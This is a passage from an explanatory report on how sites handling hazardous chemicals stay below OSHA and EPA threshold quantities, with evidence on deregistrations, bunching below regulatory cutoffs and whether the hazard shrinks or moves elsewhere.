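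An operator can stay below a threshold by using a tank too small to hold that amount, such as a 9,000-pound ammonia tank where the threshold is 10,000 pounds. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication for environmental and safety managers, lists shrinking a tank among the ways to stay out of RMP. If physical changes cost too much, it suggests asking the state to write a limit on the chemical into one of the site's permits, such as the operating permit that larger sources of air pollution need under the Clean Air Act. Not every state will agree to that. A regulator must also be able to enforce the limit, so the permit should require records such as daily or weekly use, receipts for every addition, or a logbook of the level in the tank.

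A permit limit of this kind keeps a regulator involved at a site that has left RMP, whereas under the Kuiper letter the employer keeps the proof until someone asks for it. In its first PSM instruction, in September 1992, OSHA told inspectors that during every scheduled inspection in general industry, whatever the reason for the inspection, they should determine whether the standard applied. That gives an employer some reason to keep the records, but only at workplaces that OSHA inspects.

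Many small sites are below the threshold without trying to be. In its 1994 directive, OSHA answered a question about businesses that fill propane cylinders for barbecues and camper vans. According to the question, most of them have less than 10,000 pounds. An inspector can't tell from the quantity alone whether a business with 9,000 pounds has carefully avoided PSM or is just small.

### Chlorine in one-ton containers

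Water plants often buy chlorine in one-ton containers. A full container holds 2,000 pounds, which is above PSM's threshold of 1,500 pounds but below RMP's threshold of 2,500. Two full containers in the same room hold 4,000 pounds and exceed both.

Suppose a plant uses 50 pounds of chlorine a day from one-ton containers, each of which lasts 40 days. The plant cannot stop disinfecting, so the next container has to arrive before the first runs out. Under eCFR's *Threshold determination*, RMP applies only when the quantity in a process "exceeds" the threshold, which is 2,500 pounds for chlorine. The new container can therefore arrive once the old one is down to 500 pounds, a ten-day supply. If it arrives a day earlier, the plant has 2,550 pounds and RMP applies. With careful scheduling, the plant can run all year on one-ton containers without entering the program.

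Under this schedule, a second full container never stands next to the first, but a leak from the container in use can still release up to 2,000 pounds.

To get below PSM's threshold as well, the plant has to replace its one-ton chlorine containers with 150-pound cylinders. PSM applies at 1,500 pounds, which is exactly ten cylinders, so the plant can keep at most nine together, or 1,350 pounds. A single failed vessel can now release 150 pounds instead of 2,000, a large improvement for workers and neighbors. But workers now change cylinders about 120 times a year, where they used to change containers about nine times, and each change can cause a small leak. A fire in the storage room could still open all nine cylinders.

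### Spreading the stock around the site

When an employer cannot manage with less of a chemical, Appendix C suggests spreading it among several places on the site so that a release in one will not cause a release in another. OSHA's February 1992 notice had already allowed for this.

The 1994 directive made the suggestion a test of coverage. An employer asked whether PSM would apply to ammonia divided into smaller lots in separate systems or locations. OSHA answered that, from a storage standpoint, it would not if no lot exceeded the threshold and a release from one storage area would not cause or contribute to a release from another. The usual counting rules for connected and nearby vessels determine whether the lots are separate enough.

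Workplaces that use chemicals with very low thresholds have the most trouble staying below them. OSHA told one manufacturer in a letter that it could divide its storage of thionyl chloride, a reactive liquid with a threshold of 250 pounds, into smaller amounts. But vessels on the assembly line also counted if they were near enough to the store for one release to involve both. So a company with 200 pounds in its store and 100 pounds on a line that close would have a covered process of 300 pounds.

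Dispersal changes the size and number of possible accidents without changing the total stock. Suppose an employer replaces one 18,000-pound ammonia tank with two 9,000-pound tanks far enough apart to count separately. If every tank has the same small chance p of failing completely in a given year, the average amount released per year is

one tank: p × 18,000 pounds

two tanks: 2p × 9,000 pounds = p × 18,000 pounds

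The average is the same. With two tanks, the site is twice as likely to have an accident, but the accident will be half as large unless something hits both tanks. This can be safer where the nearest houses are beyond the reach of the smaller cloud. The calculation also assumes that p does not change. PSM's inspections, procedures and hazard reviews are meant to keep p low, and they are no longer mandatory once the employer splits the tank.

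EHS Daily Advisor similarly advises, for RMP, moving a tank so that a release from another process would no longer affect it. Moving a tank a substantial distance protects against fires that spread. If the tank holds a toxic gas that does not readily trigger releases from nearby tanks, though, the employer may not have to move it far, as OSHA's example of the two neighboring ammonia tanks suggests.

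### Solutions just under the listed strength

Some chemicals are listed only at or above a certain concentration. RMP sets a minimum for four: ammonia (20 percent), hydrochloric acid (37 percent), hydrofluoric acid (50 percent) and nitric acid (80 percent). An operator who buys a slightly weaker solution does not have to count any of it toward the threshold, according to EPA's *Calculating thresholds for toxic substances with concentration qualifiers*. For instance, a site has to count the ammonia in a 25 percent solution but can ignore a 15 percent solution entirely.

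Suppliers sell ammonia solution at about 19 percent, one point under the cutoff. Power plants are among the buyers, because they use ammonia to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The threshold for ammonia solutions is 20,000 pounds, and it applies to the ammonia alone. At exactly 20 percent, an operator therefore needs more than 100,000 pounds of solution to exceed it:

100,000 lb × 20% = 20,000 lb of ammonia

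At 19 percent, no amount of solution exceeds it. Compare three ways of stocking the same plant:

| Stock of solution | Ammonia in it | Does RMP apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One tank, 100,000 lb at 29% | 29,000 lb | Yes |
| One tank, 100,000 lb at 19% | 19,000 lb | No |
| Two tanks, 200,000 lb at 19% | 38,000 lb | No |

An operator who refills the original tank with the weaker solution stores a third less ammonia, in a form that gives off gas more slowly after a spill. This is a worthwhile gain in safety, though it requires about 50 percent more deliveries. An operator who adds a second tank to make up for the weaker solution stores more ammonia than before and still leaves the program. The effect on safety depends on the strength the plant would otherwise have bought and how much it stores, since the difference between 19 and 20 percent is itself trivial.

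OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* includes ammonia solutions only above 44 percent, so switching from anhydrous ammonia to a 29 percent solution is enough to take a plant out of PSM. Diluting further to 19 percent makes no difference under PSM, but a plant that stores a lot of solution needs one weaker than 29 percent to leave RMP too.

Sometimes the dilution takes place during delivery. In one of OSHA's examples, a tank truck delivers hydrogen peroxide at 60 percent. PSM lists hydrogen peroxide at 52 percent or more, with a threshold of 7,500 pounds. The truck's driver mixes in water between the delivery hose and the plant's storage tank, without help from the plant's workers, so the tank receives only weaker peroxide. OSHA does not apply PSM because the truck is under the Department of Transportation's rules during unloading and the peroxide in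 the tank is below the listed strength. The weaker peroxide is safer to store, but the driver still brings the strong peroxide onto the site and dilutes it there.

Operators could once keep many more chemicals below the threshold by diluting them. Under the 1994 directive, a threshold with no stated concentration applied only to the pure or "commercial grade" chemical, so a weaker mixture generally wasn't covered. OSHA's one percent test of 2016 changed this for most entries in Appendix A. Dilution still works for entries with a listed concentration and for those that cover only the water-free form.

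### Refrigeration systems that hold less ammonia

Large cold stores commonly use ammonia as a refrigerant, and OSHA applies the 10,000-pound threshold to the whole system. A conventional system can hold a lot of ammonia because pumps send the liquid through long pipes to coolers all over the building. The pumps send more than the coolers evaporate, and large vessels collect what comes back.

A low-charge system does the same cooling with less ammonia. One design feeds each cooler only about as much liquid ammonia as it can evaporate. Another keeps the ammonia in the machinery room and uses it to chill carbon dioxide or a glycol solution, which then circulates through the rooms where people work. A third replaces the central plant with packaged units on the roof, each with its own short ammonia loop.

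Either of two projects would end PSM and RMP coverage for a cold store whose conventional system holds 12,000 pounds of ammonia. Removing a storage vessel and running the rest of the system at 9,900 pounds would cut the largest possible release by 17.5 percent, but long ammonia pipes would still run above the same workers. Confining the ammonia to the machinery room and using only 3,000 pounds would cut the largest possible release by 75 percent, and a leak in the storage rooms would release carbon dioxide instead of ammonia. Carbon dioxide can also suffocate people, so those rooms would still need gas alarms.

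Packaged units again raise the question of what counts as one process. Suppose a very large cold store has 30 units on its roof, each holding 400 pounds of ammonia, for a total of 12,000 pounds, with no pipes between them. Under OSHA's reasoning about the two ammonia tanks, each unit is a separate process and PSM applies to none of them, because a leak from one would not cause a leak from the next. But a fire that swept the building could release everything, so under OSHA's reasoning about hydrogen fluoride cylinders in an open warehouse, the units are one process of 12,000 pounds. The owner would have to decide how plausible such a fire is and be able to defend the answer. The question would not arise if the total were under 10,000 pounds, which is a good reason to design for well below that amount.

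### Switching to an unlisted chemical

The most thorough way to stay below a threshold is to stop using the listed chemical. Many drinking-water and wastewater plants have replaced chlorine gas with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, and some disinfect with ultraviolet light. Neither PSM nor RMP lists sodium hypochlorite. A ruptured bleach tank spills corrosive liquid, but it does not send a cloud of chlorine across the neighborhood as a ruptured chlorine container can.

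Substitution works this well only if the new chemical is less dangerous, and the lists are an imperfect guide to that. Sodium hypochlorite gives off chlorine gas if someone pumps acid into it by mistake, and the two rules largely leave out accidents caused by mixing substances that are harmless apart. Fertilizer is a more worrying case. A farm supplier that replaced anhydrous ammonia with solid ammonium nitrate would drop out of RMP, but it would then hold a material that neither agency lists and that can detonate in a fire.

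### Avoidance as the rule's intended effect

Chemical engineers have argued since the 1970s that the surest protection against a chemical is to have less of it. The British engineer Trevor Kletz summarized the idea in a phrase the industry still repeats, "what you don't have, can't leak." The idea grew into a set of principles called inherently safer design, which call for smaller amounts, safer substances, milder conditions and simpler equipment before adding alarms and relief valves. Most of the methods above follow one of these principles. Ordering less and redesigning a refrigeration system reduce the amount, replacing chlorine gas with bleach provides a safer substance, and using a weaker solution makes the conditions milder.

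On this view, an operator who gets below the threshold has done what the rule was meant to achieve. PSM does not require employers to hold less of a chemical. They must record a maximum intended inventory, but they can set it at whatever level they choose. The threshold is the only part of the standard that rewards a smaller stock, and it does so without an inspection or an engineer's proof that a smaller stock is feasible. Some water plants that gave up chlorine gas have reported that what they learned while complying with RMP helped persuade them to do so.

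The duties also do not prevent every accident. Sites in RMP still report dozens of serious accidents a year, and in some years more than a hundred, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Testimony on EPAs RMP Proposal* (2026). A hazard analysis can miss something and a maintenance program can lapse, but chlorine that is no longer on the site cannot escape from it, even if the operator becomes careless.

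The regulators have mostly encouraged reductions. In a 1992 instruction, OSHA considered a plant where a fire could spread from one process to the next and there was no land to move them apart. It included smaller inventories among the appropriate remedies. EPA went further in 2024 by requiring the highest-risk sites to study safer technology. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, defended that requirement in its testimony.

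The problem is that operators get the full regulatory benefit as soon as they drop below the threshold. The cold store's owner gains as much regulatory relief from removing 2,100 pounds as from removing 9,000, and removing 2,100 is probably far cheaper. Once the store is down to 9,900 pounds, PSM and RMP give the owner no reason to go lower. The owner also does not have to carry out the hazard analysis that might have shown a better design, and EPA's requirement to study safer alternatives never applied to sites outside the program.

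A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take the average yearly release as the chance of a major failure multiplied by the amount in the system. For the cold store that goes from 12,000 pounds to 9,900, the break-even point is

12,000 / 9,900 = 1.21

If the chance of a failure rises by more than about 21 percent once the owner stops reviewing hazards and testing equipment on schedule, the average release is larger than it was before the owner trimmed the stock. For the store that cuts its stock to 3,000 pounds, the chance would have to quadruple. The smaller increase is easy to imagine at a business that no longer has to document its maintenance, and much more plausible than a fourfold one. A sensible owner might keep up the testing anyway, and large releases may do more harm per pound than small ones, which would favor the reduction.

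The case for avoidance is strong when an operator goes far below the threshold or replaces the chemical with something plainly safer. It is weak when a site stops a few hundred pounds short, and weaker still when the reduction exists only in a logbook or comes from dividing the same inventory with a new wall. The general duty clauses still apply in all these cases, as EHS Daily Advisor notes, but they do not replace the lost hazard analysis.

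OSHA's guidance also offers a less drastic way to ease the burden on small businesses. Because cold stores tend to be alike, as do water treatment plants, Appendix C suggests that their trade associations prepare a generic hazard analysis, built from a checklist or what-if questions, for each member to adapt. A small operator could then afford to stay in PSM. One who still preferred to leave could at least go through the checklist before deciding how much ammonia to remove.

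## How often operators drop below thresholds

The most direct evidence on how often operators drop below a threshold quantity comes from the notices they send EPA when a site leaves RMP. By October 2016, 1,215 sites had left because they reported reducing their stock, about one in six departures. The notices don't record how far below the threshold those sites went. Economists had better data on two other environmental rules with cutoffs, one for air pollution permits and one for chemical spills. In both, they found bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just below the cutoff.

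### The deregistration counts

The figures come from a comment on EPA's 2022 proposal to amend RMP, and EPA repeated them in its February 2026 proposal. They add up to 7,505 deregistered sites.

| Reason given | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer used any regulated substance | 1,998 | 26.6% |
| Closed | 1,888 | 25.2% |
| No reason given | 1,470 | 19.6% |
| Reduced stock below the thresholds | 1,215 | 16.2% |
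| Other | 934 | 12.4% |

If the sites that gave no reason are left out, the share that reduced their stock rises to 20 percent. If all of those sites and all the "other" sites had reduced their stock, the share would be 48 percent. The first plans were due in June 1999, so the 1,215 sites that left RMP by holding less did so over about 17 years, or roughly 70 a year. The program now covers about 11,500 sites, so such exits are regular but not common.

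More sites eliminated their regulated chemicals than reduced them below the threshold. The two groups total 3,213 sites, or 43 percent of departures. If the threshold should push operators toward smaller stocks, it is fair to count many of these as successes, though some of the chemical may have gone to another site.

EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013) has boxes for a reduced inventory, no further use of any regulated substance, the end of operations, and "other". It has no field for the amount still on site. A cold store that cut its ammonia from 12,000 pounds to 9,900 would tick the same box as one that cut it to 3,000. A water plant that switched from chlorine gas to bleach would tick the box for no further use, and so would a factory that sent its chlorine work to a contractor.

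The form also does not record the operator's motive. EPA's guidance on processes that drop below the threshold gives the example of a plant whose production has fallen. A factory that lost a big customer and now needs less ammonia would be among the 1,215, even if its owner never thought about the threshold.

The count also misses some reductions, because a site appears among the departures only when its last covered process drops out. An operator who gets one of two covered processes below the threshold does not deregister but has to update the plan within six months. So the number of deliberate reductions could be higher or lower than 1,215.

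Some sites that leave the program later return to it. EPA's *Resubmission of RMP for a facility that previously deregistered* covers an operator who deregistered because the stock was below the threshold and later became subject to the program again. So a cumulative count of departures doesn't measure how many sites stayed out.

EPA's minimal requirements may partly explain why 1,470 sites have no reason listed. According to EPA's *How to deregister facility from risk management program*, operators can deregister by sending a signed letter with the site's identification number and the date it ceased to be covered. The form is optional, and EPA does not list a reason among the things the letter should include.

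### Optional questions for departing sites

EPA has tried to learn more from these sites, but only through voluntary reporting. Several commenters on the 2022 proposal wanted every RMP site to report the safer technologies it had considered or adopted. They pointed out that about 95 percent of sites would otherwise report nothing. In its final rule, EPA (2024) required reports only from sites that had to study safer technology. It invited all others, including deregistered ones, to report voluntarily.

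EPA envisioned that a site would report whether it had adopted an inherently safer design and which of the four principles it had followed, mostly with check boxes, dates and numbers. EPA put the invitation to deregistered sites in the explanation that accompanied the rule, so they had no duty to respond.

In 2026 EPA proposed adding optional fields about safer technologies to the deregistration form. The proposal would not change the regulation, because a site that leaves is no longer subject to RMP and any further information it gives has to be voluntary. EPA hopes to learn which changes operators make when they leave and whether other sites could copy them.

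Optional questions would probably add more to the record of good solutions than to the count of marginal ones. A town that has just replaced its chlorine gas has a success to report, but a warehouse owner who removed 300 pounds of a chemical and built a wall has little to gain from describing the change. A fifth of the departing sites gave no reason even when they only had to check a box.

EPA has also acknowledged that it sometimes loses accident and safety data when a site leaves the program. This is a serious gap because the best way to judge a reduction would be to compare the site's accidents before and after, but an operator who drops below the threshold stops filing the five-year accident history.

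### Sites that never had to file

Operators who deregister from RMP leave a notice. PSM has no registration, so dropping below its thresholds leaves no such record. An operator who designs a new plant to hold 9,500 pounds of ammonia, just under the RMP threshold, never files a plan under that rule. Such operators may avoid regulation most thoroughly, since they can choose the tank size before they buy.

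Tier II reports could fill part of the gap. Under a 1986 federal law, sites send these yearly chemical inventories to state and local emergency planners. The reporting thresholds are much lower than RMP's, so a site with 500 pounds of ammonia has to report it. A researcher could plot the amount of ammonia at each site and look for a cluster of sites just under RMP's 10,000-pound threshold.

A plot of Tier II quantities would need careful reading. These quantities are generally totals for a site, while PSM and RMP count by process, so a site with 8,000 pounds in each of two separate tanks would appear well above the threshold even though neither tank exceeds it. Sites often report a range instead of an exact weight, which can hide the difference between 6,000 pounds and 9,900. Tanks and cylinders also come in standard sizes. If a popular tank holds 9,000 pounds, the plot will show a cluster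 there whether or not anyone is avoiding a rule.

### The lapsed security program

Another federal program once tracked chemical stocks more closely. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. Sites reported their holdings of certain chemicals, and the agency decided which sites were high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards.

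The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what became of the program in *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 study. It found that about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 percent, were classed as high-risk in 2023. The classification depended mainly on the quantities and concentrations of chemicals that a site held or planned to hold. A site could therefore leave the high-risk group by cutting its stock or using a weaker solution, much as it could leave RMP.

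In Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*, a CISA official described how facilities entered and left the program as their holdings rose and fell. These departures are evidence that stocks changed, but they are weaker evidence that operators were avoiding thresholds. The agency assessed each site's risk, so a site that left the high-risk group was not necessarily keeping its stock just below a published threshold.

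The program ended because Congress let its authority expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). As a result, according to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can't require sites to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, and it no longer inspects the sites.

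The lapse of CFATS also ended the reports that could have shown whether the program had been holding stocks down. If it had, some sites should have let their stocks grow after the lapse. About four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and warned that others could be stockpiling. The estimate did not cover existing sites that had raised their stocks.

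Congress had not revived the program by September 2026, and high-risk sites were managing their own security. GAO's main concern was that these sites could no longer check staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. CISA's active chemical-sector staff had fallen from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, so the agency would have far fewer people to work out again where the chemicals are.

### Bunching below an air pollution limit

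The air permit study covers a different part of the Clean Air Act that also uses thresholds. A plant becomes a "major source" when its potential to emit a pollutant reaches a set number of tons a year, usually 100 but fewer in places with very dirty air. Major sources face stricter emission standards, more frequent permit renewals and closer enforcement. In areas that fail federal air quality standards, they must also pay for offsetting reductions elsewhere.

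In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) gathered permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states, with 426,968 yearly observations from the 1990s to the 2020s. About half the observations came from Illinois, and the 100-ton threshold applied to 82 percent of all observations. Plotting plants by their potential emissions, the economists found substantial bunching below the threshold, which they attribute to firms shrinking to avoid regulation.

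Their method assumes that without a rule, the number of plants would fall gradually as potential emissions rise, because large plants are rarer than small ones. A cluster of plants just below 100 tons and a shortage just above it are hard to explain by chance or by the ordinary economics of building a plant.

Ozaltun and colleagues then fitted a model of the firm's decision to the whole distribution. They estimated that the smallest plant a firm would let become a major source has a potential of 123.6 tons, with a standard error of 1.6. In the model, no firm chooses a size between 100 tons and about 124. Some real plants fall in that range, and they modeled these as random scatter, typically about 8 percent, around the chosen sizes.

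The estimates also imply how large the pile is. The model uses a number γ for how quickly plants become rarer with size, estimated at −0.517. A second number, T, estimated at 0.867, reflects the extra cost per ton that major sources pay and lowers the number of plants above the gap. The ratio of plants at the limit to plants between 90 and 100 tons, before any scatter, is

(100^γ − T × 123.6^γ) / (90^γ − 100^γ) = 0.0206 / 0.0052 ≈ 4

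For every plant that would be between 90 and 100 tons anyway, about four sit at the limit. This figure assumes the model is right about the shape of the distribution. The work is also still preliminary, as the economists had not yet estimated how other policies would perform.

### The plant's choice in numbers

A made-up example shows why the gap has an upper end. Suppose being a major source costs a plant a flat $57,600 a year. The plant can avoid this by shrinking to just under 100 tons, but it then gives up profitable production. The first ton is cheap to give up because the plant drops its least valuable work first, and each further ton costs more. Let the yearly loss be

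$100 × (preferred size − 100)²

| Preferred size | Yearly loss from shrinking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tons | $2,500 | Shrink |
| 115 tons | $22,500 | Shrink |
| 124 tons | $57,600 | Equal |
| 130 tons | $90,000 | Become a major source |

A plant that would otherwise keep 105 tons loses very little by shrinking and avoids the whole cost of complying. For a plant at 130 tons, shrinking costs more than complying. I chose the figures so that the break-even point, 124 tons, would match the estimated gap, but any flat compliance cost produces a break-even point, and a higher cost raises it.

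A plant that drops below a threshold also avoids some attention from regulators. Ozaltun and colleagues found that enforcement was about half a standard deviation higher for major sources, as measured by a combined index of inspections, certifications, violations and penalties.

### Permitted and actual emissions

Potential to emit is the most a plant could release under its permit, given its design, its pollution controls and any limit on its operating hours. Ozaltun and colleagues compared this with actual emissions at plants near the thresholds and found that the plants emitted roughly a fifth of the permitted amount.

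A plant with the potential to emit 120 tons might actually emit only 24. If its owner accepts a limit on operating hours that lowers the potential to 99 tons, the plant is no longer classed as a major source, but it can still emit 24 tons. Bunching of permit limits just below the threshold is good evidence that firms respond to it, but doesn't prove that the air gets cleaner.

Some permit changes record reductions that have already happened. In 2019 ExxonMobil amended a permit in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to remove emission sources from rubber production that it had already shut down. Such an amendment lowers a plant's potential to emit on the day the regulator approves it, though the emissions stopped earlier. Ozaltun and colleagues consider potential to emit hard to manipulate because consultants and EPA calculate it unit by unit, but they think manipulation is possible.

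### Spill scores in Massachusetts

A score that depends on judgment is easier to adjust. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a hazardous spill has to hire a licensed private specialist to assess it. Until 2014, the specialist gave each site a numerical score for the danger to people and wildlife. Sites above the main cutoff went into Tier I and needed a permit and some state oversight of the cleanup, while those at or below it went into Tier II and needed neither a permit nor direct oversight.

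Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, found substantial bunching of scores just below the cutoffs. They estimated that a smooth distribution would have put over 20 percent more sites in Tier I. Within the range where a specialist could plausibly lower a score below the cutoff, 40 percent of scores had come down.

One part of the scoresheet let specialists adjust the total on their own judgment. They rarely used it, except for sites that would otherwise have fallen just inside a more serious tier. Setting these adjustments to zero would alone have raised the number of Tier I sites by 13 percent, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the manipulation. That is an upper limit, since specialists without this option might have manipulated other parts of the score instead.

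The incentive is easy to see. A specialist often scored and cleaned up a site for one fixed price, and so kept whatever a lighter cleanup saved. In Marion and West's model, the specialist lowers the score when

λ × w > φ

where w is what the client saves, λ is the specialist's share of it, and φ is the cost of misreporting, such as a damaged reputation or a legal penalty. Because φ grows as the true score gets further from the cutoff, the model predicts manipulation mainly of sites that are slightly too dangerous for Tier II.

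The lower scores affected cleanup. Sites just inside Tier II were less likely to reach a permanent cleanup with no significant risk, and more likely to end with restrictions on land use. Manipulation was more common in neighborhoods with lower incomes, lower property values and larger nonwhite populations. When the state stopped using scores to assign tiers in 2014, the share of sites in the most favorable tier fell substantially.

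### What carries over to chemical stocks

The two studies make it likely that some operators deliberately keep their chemicals just below a threshold quantity. PSM and RMP have a similar sharp cutoff. Ozaltun and colleagues list the European Union's Seveso directives, which set quantity limits to prevent chemical disasters, among rules of the same general type as the air permits.

The 24 percent gap does not carry over to RMP because it reflects what major-source status costs a plant and how much production the plant loses by shrinking. RMP's paperwork takes a large manufacturer far longer than a small business, so the gap should differ between them. It should also differ between a cold store that can remove a storage vessel and a chemical plant that needs every pound in its reactor. If the gap were 24 percent, an operator whose ammonia system would otherwise hold up to 12,400 pounds would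 reduce it to 10,000.

PSM and RMP also differ from air permits in what they measure. They count the chemical actually present, so a real reduction below the threshold always makes the largest possible release from that process smaller. A lower air permit limit doesn't guarantee this. However, a regulator approves the air permit, while nobody has to approve a chemical stock below the threshold.

The Massachusetts results are most relevant to the parts of the chemical rules that depend on judgment. The weight in a tank is easy to check, but whether two tanks are far enough apart to count separately is a matter of judgment, and the employer makes that judgment first. A consultant whom the employer pays to make it has much the same conflict of interest as the spill specialists. If misreporting is common under PSM or RMP, it is probably more common in these judgments than in the reported weights.

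Neither study has a good equivalent for substitution. In the air permit model, a plant shrinks as little as it can, like the cold store that stops at 9,900 pounds. Chemical operators can also switch to an unlisted substance, and the deregistration counts suggest that they often do. For every ten sites that left RMP by reducing their stock, about sixteen no longer used a regulated substance.

The RMP plans already on file would allow a partial test. Operators report the maximum quantity of each chemical in a covered process to two significant digits, so a researcher could look for a shortage of ammonia processes between 10,000 and about 12,000 pounds. A shortage would suggest that operators who would otherwise have been in that range had dropped below it. The plans couldn't show how much ammonia those operators kept, but Tier II reports might, at sites with a single ammonia system.

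## Whether the hazard shrinks or moves

When the amount of a chemical in a process drops below its threshold quantity, the site's neighbors usually face a smaller worst-case accident. Whether people in general are safer depends on what happened to the chemical, which EPA does not track. There are four possible outcomes, and more than one can occur at a single site.

| Outcome | Example | Effect |
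|---|---|---|
| The chemical is gone | A waterworks switches from chlorine gas to ultraviolet light | No chlorine can escape at the plant or on the way to it |
| The site holds less | A cold store redesigns its system to run on 3,000 pounds of ammonia instead of 12,000 | The largest possible release is smaller |
| Someone else holds it | A factory orders smaller loads and its supplier stores the rest | Part of the danger moves to the supplier's depot and the road |
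| Another hazard replaces it | A farm supplier stops selling ammonia and stocks ammonium nitrate | The site can no longer release a toxic cloud, but it can explode |

The deregistration notices do not show whether the hazard shrank or moved. Part of it moves even in the usual example of success, when a waterworks replaces chlorine gas with bleach. Manufacturers usually make bleach from chlorine, so some of the chlorine the waterworks used to receive goes to a bleach factory instead.

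That transfer may well be an improvement. A large bleach factory is likely to be covered by RMP already and to employ engineers, so one more container of chlorine there probably adds less risk than the same container at a small-town waterworks. It is more worrying when a stock ends up spread across several sites, each below the threshold, because the total amount is the same and nobody has to analyze the hazard at any of them.

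### Splitting an explosive stock

For explosives, it is possible to work out what splitting a stock does. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive mass:

R = k × M^(1/3)

Here M is the mass, and k depends on the substance and the pressure. The area inside that distance is

A = π × R² = π × k² × M^(2/3)

Doubling the mass therefore increases the radius by 26 percent and the area by 59 percent.

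OSHA set its thresholds for reactive chemicals at the amount whose explosion would produce an overpressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 meters. A company with nearly twice that amount at one site could move half to a distant second site, leaving both stocks just under the threshold.

| Arrangement | Radius | Area per site | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stock at one site | 126 m | 5.0 hectares | 5.0 hectares |
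| Half at each of two sites | 100 m | 3.1 hectares | 6.3 hectares |

The worst explosion now covers 37 percent less ground, but the total area exposed to a possible explosion has grown by 26 percent. Spreading a stock over ten sites would more than double the total area. These percentages are the same for any pressure limit.

If each site has the same yearly chance of exploding as the original, the average area damaged per year also rises by 26 percent. The average weight of chemical involved stays the same, as in the earlier example of the two ammonia tanks. To cancel the increase, each of the two new sites would have to be about 21 percent less likely to explode than the original, even though PSM no longer applies to them.

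Location can outweigh all of this. With 2,000 people per square kilometer around the first site, the undivided stock endangers about 100 people. After the split, 63 of them are still within range. If the second site is in a district with 500 people per square kilometer, it adds 16 people who were not in range before, for a total of 79. If the second district is as crowded as the first, the total is 126. The split lowers the total only if the second district is less than about 59 percent as densely populated as the first.

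For toxic gases, the danger distance grows with the square root of the release rate if the sideways and upward spread in OSHA's dispersion formula both grow in proportion to distance. The area under the plume then grows in direct proportion to the release rate, so splitting the stock leaves the total area unchanged. On a calm night, plumes spread upward more slowly, and two half-sized releases would cover less ground in total than one large one. The case for splitting stocks is therefore stronger for chlorine or ammonia than for explosives.

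### More deliveries

The plant in the earlier example uses 60,000 pounds of ammonia a year and gets below the 10,000-pound threshold by taking eight deliveries instead of four. Suppose the supplier's depot is 50 miles away.

| | Four deliveries | Eight deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock | 9,500 lb | 5,750 lb |
| Hose connections per year | 4 | 8 |
| Miles driven with ammonia aboard | 200 | 400 |
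| Ammonia on each truck | 15,000 lb | 7,500 lb |

With twice the mileage, the plant's deliveries should lead to twice as many crashes, each involving half as much ammonia. The expected total spilled on the road would stay the same if every crash released the same fraction of the load. A supplier might instead keep using a large tanker and have it visit two customers on one trip. That would add fewer miles, but the tanker would carry more than one plant's order for part of the way.

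Unloading is a separate risk. Let p be the chance that the storage tank fails in a given year, and h the chance that something goes wrong during one delivery. If a failed delivery releases 500 pounds on average, then

ammonia saved by the smaller stock = p × (9,500 − 5,750) = 3,750p pounds a year

ammonia added by four more deliveries = 4 × h × 500 = 2,000h pounds a year

The two are equal when h is about 1.9 times p. If a single delivery is more likely than that to go wrong, the plant releases more ammonia on average than before. This could easily happen, because tanks seldom fail outright.

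Who a release endangers matters as well as its average weight. A 500-pound leak beside the truck mainly endangers the driver and the plant's workers, whereas a failed tank can endanger the neighborhood. Storing less and taking more deliveries may therefore reduce the risk to the public but increase it for workers. PSM requires written procedures and training for filling the tank, but those duties end once the plant drops below the threshold, even though it now fills the tank twice as often.

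### Evidence of leakage from air pollution rules

Leakage is the movement of a regulated activity to places or firms the rule does not cover. Nobody appears to have measured it for chemical stocks under PSM or RMP. The best evidence comes from a different part of the Clean Air Act and concerns jobs and routine air pollution, not accident risk.

In the 1970s the act imposed stricter duties on factories in counties whose air exceeded federal pollution limits. In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) used confidential Census records to study plants in heavily polluting industries over twenty years. They treated 274 counties as regulated because monitors there had recorded too much airborne dust and soot in 1971 and 1972. They compared how plants changed in those counties and elsewhere.

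Employment at the regulated plants fell by 26 percent and sales by 30 percent, relative to the unregulated plants. A significant part of the decline came from plant closures, especially by companies that owned several plants. These companies also expanded their plants in unregulated counties, and counties closer to the regulated areas gained jobs.

A relative decline in employment can combine losses at regulated plants with growth elsewhere. Suppose two plants each start with 100 workers, and the regulated one shrinks to 84 while the other grows to 110. The gap between them is 26 workers, but the regulated plant lost only 16. Curtis and colleagues separated the two effects using a model of trade and production across the country. They attributed about 60 percent of the relative employment decline to shrinkage in regulated areas and about 40 percent to growth elsewhere. The 40 percent is a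 share of the gap, so it does not mean that 40 percent of the lost jobs moved.

Leakage on this scale did not cancel the benefits. The model implies that the regulation cut pollution-related deaths by 1.7 percent, or about 10,500 a year, and raised prices in the regulated industries by about 2 percent. Curtis and colleagues also found no increase in pollution in unregulated counties. They suggest that extra production there offset the drop in pollution drifting in from regulated counties.

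Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, used EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their releases of several hundred chemicals, to compare unregulated plants with plants near air monitors that had recorded particulate levels above the limit. When an average plant came under regulation, air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 13 percent. This increase offset 57 percent of the reductions regulated firms made.

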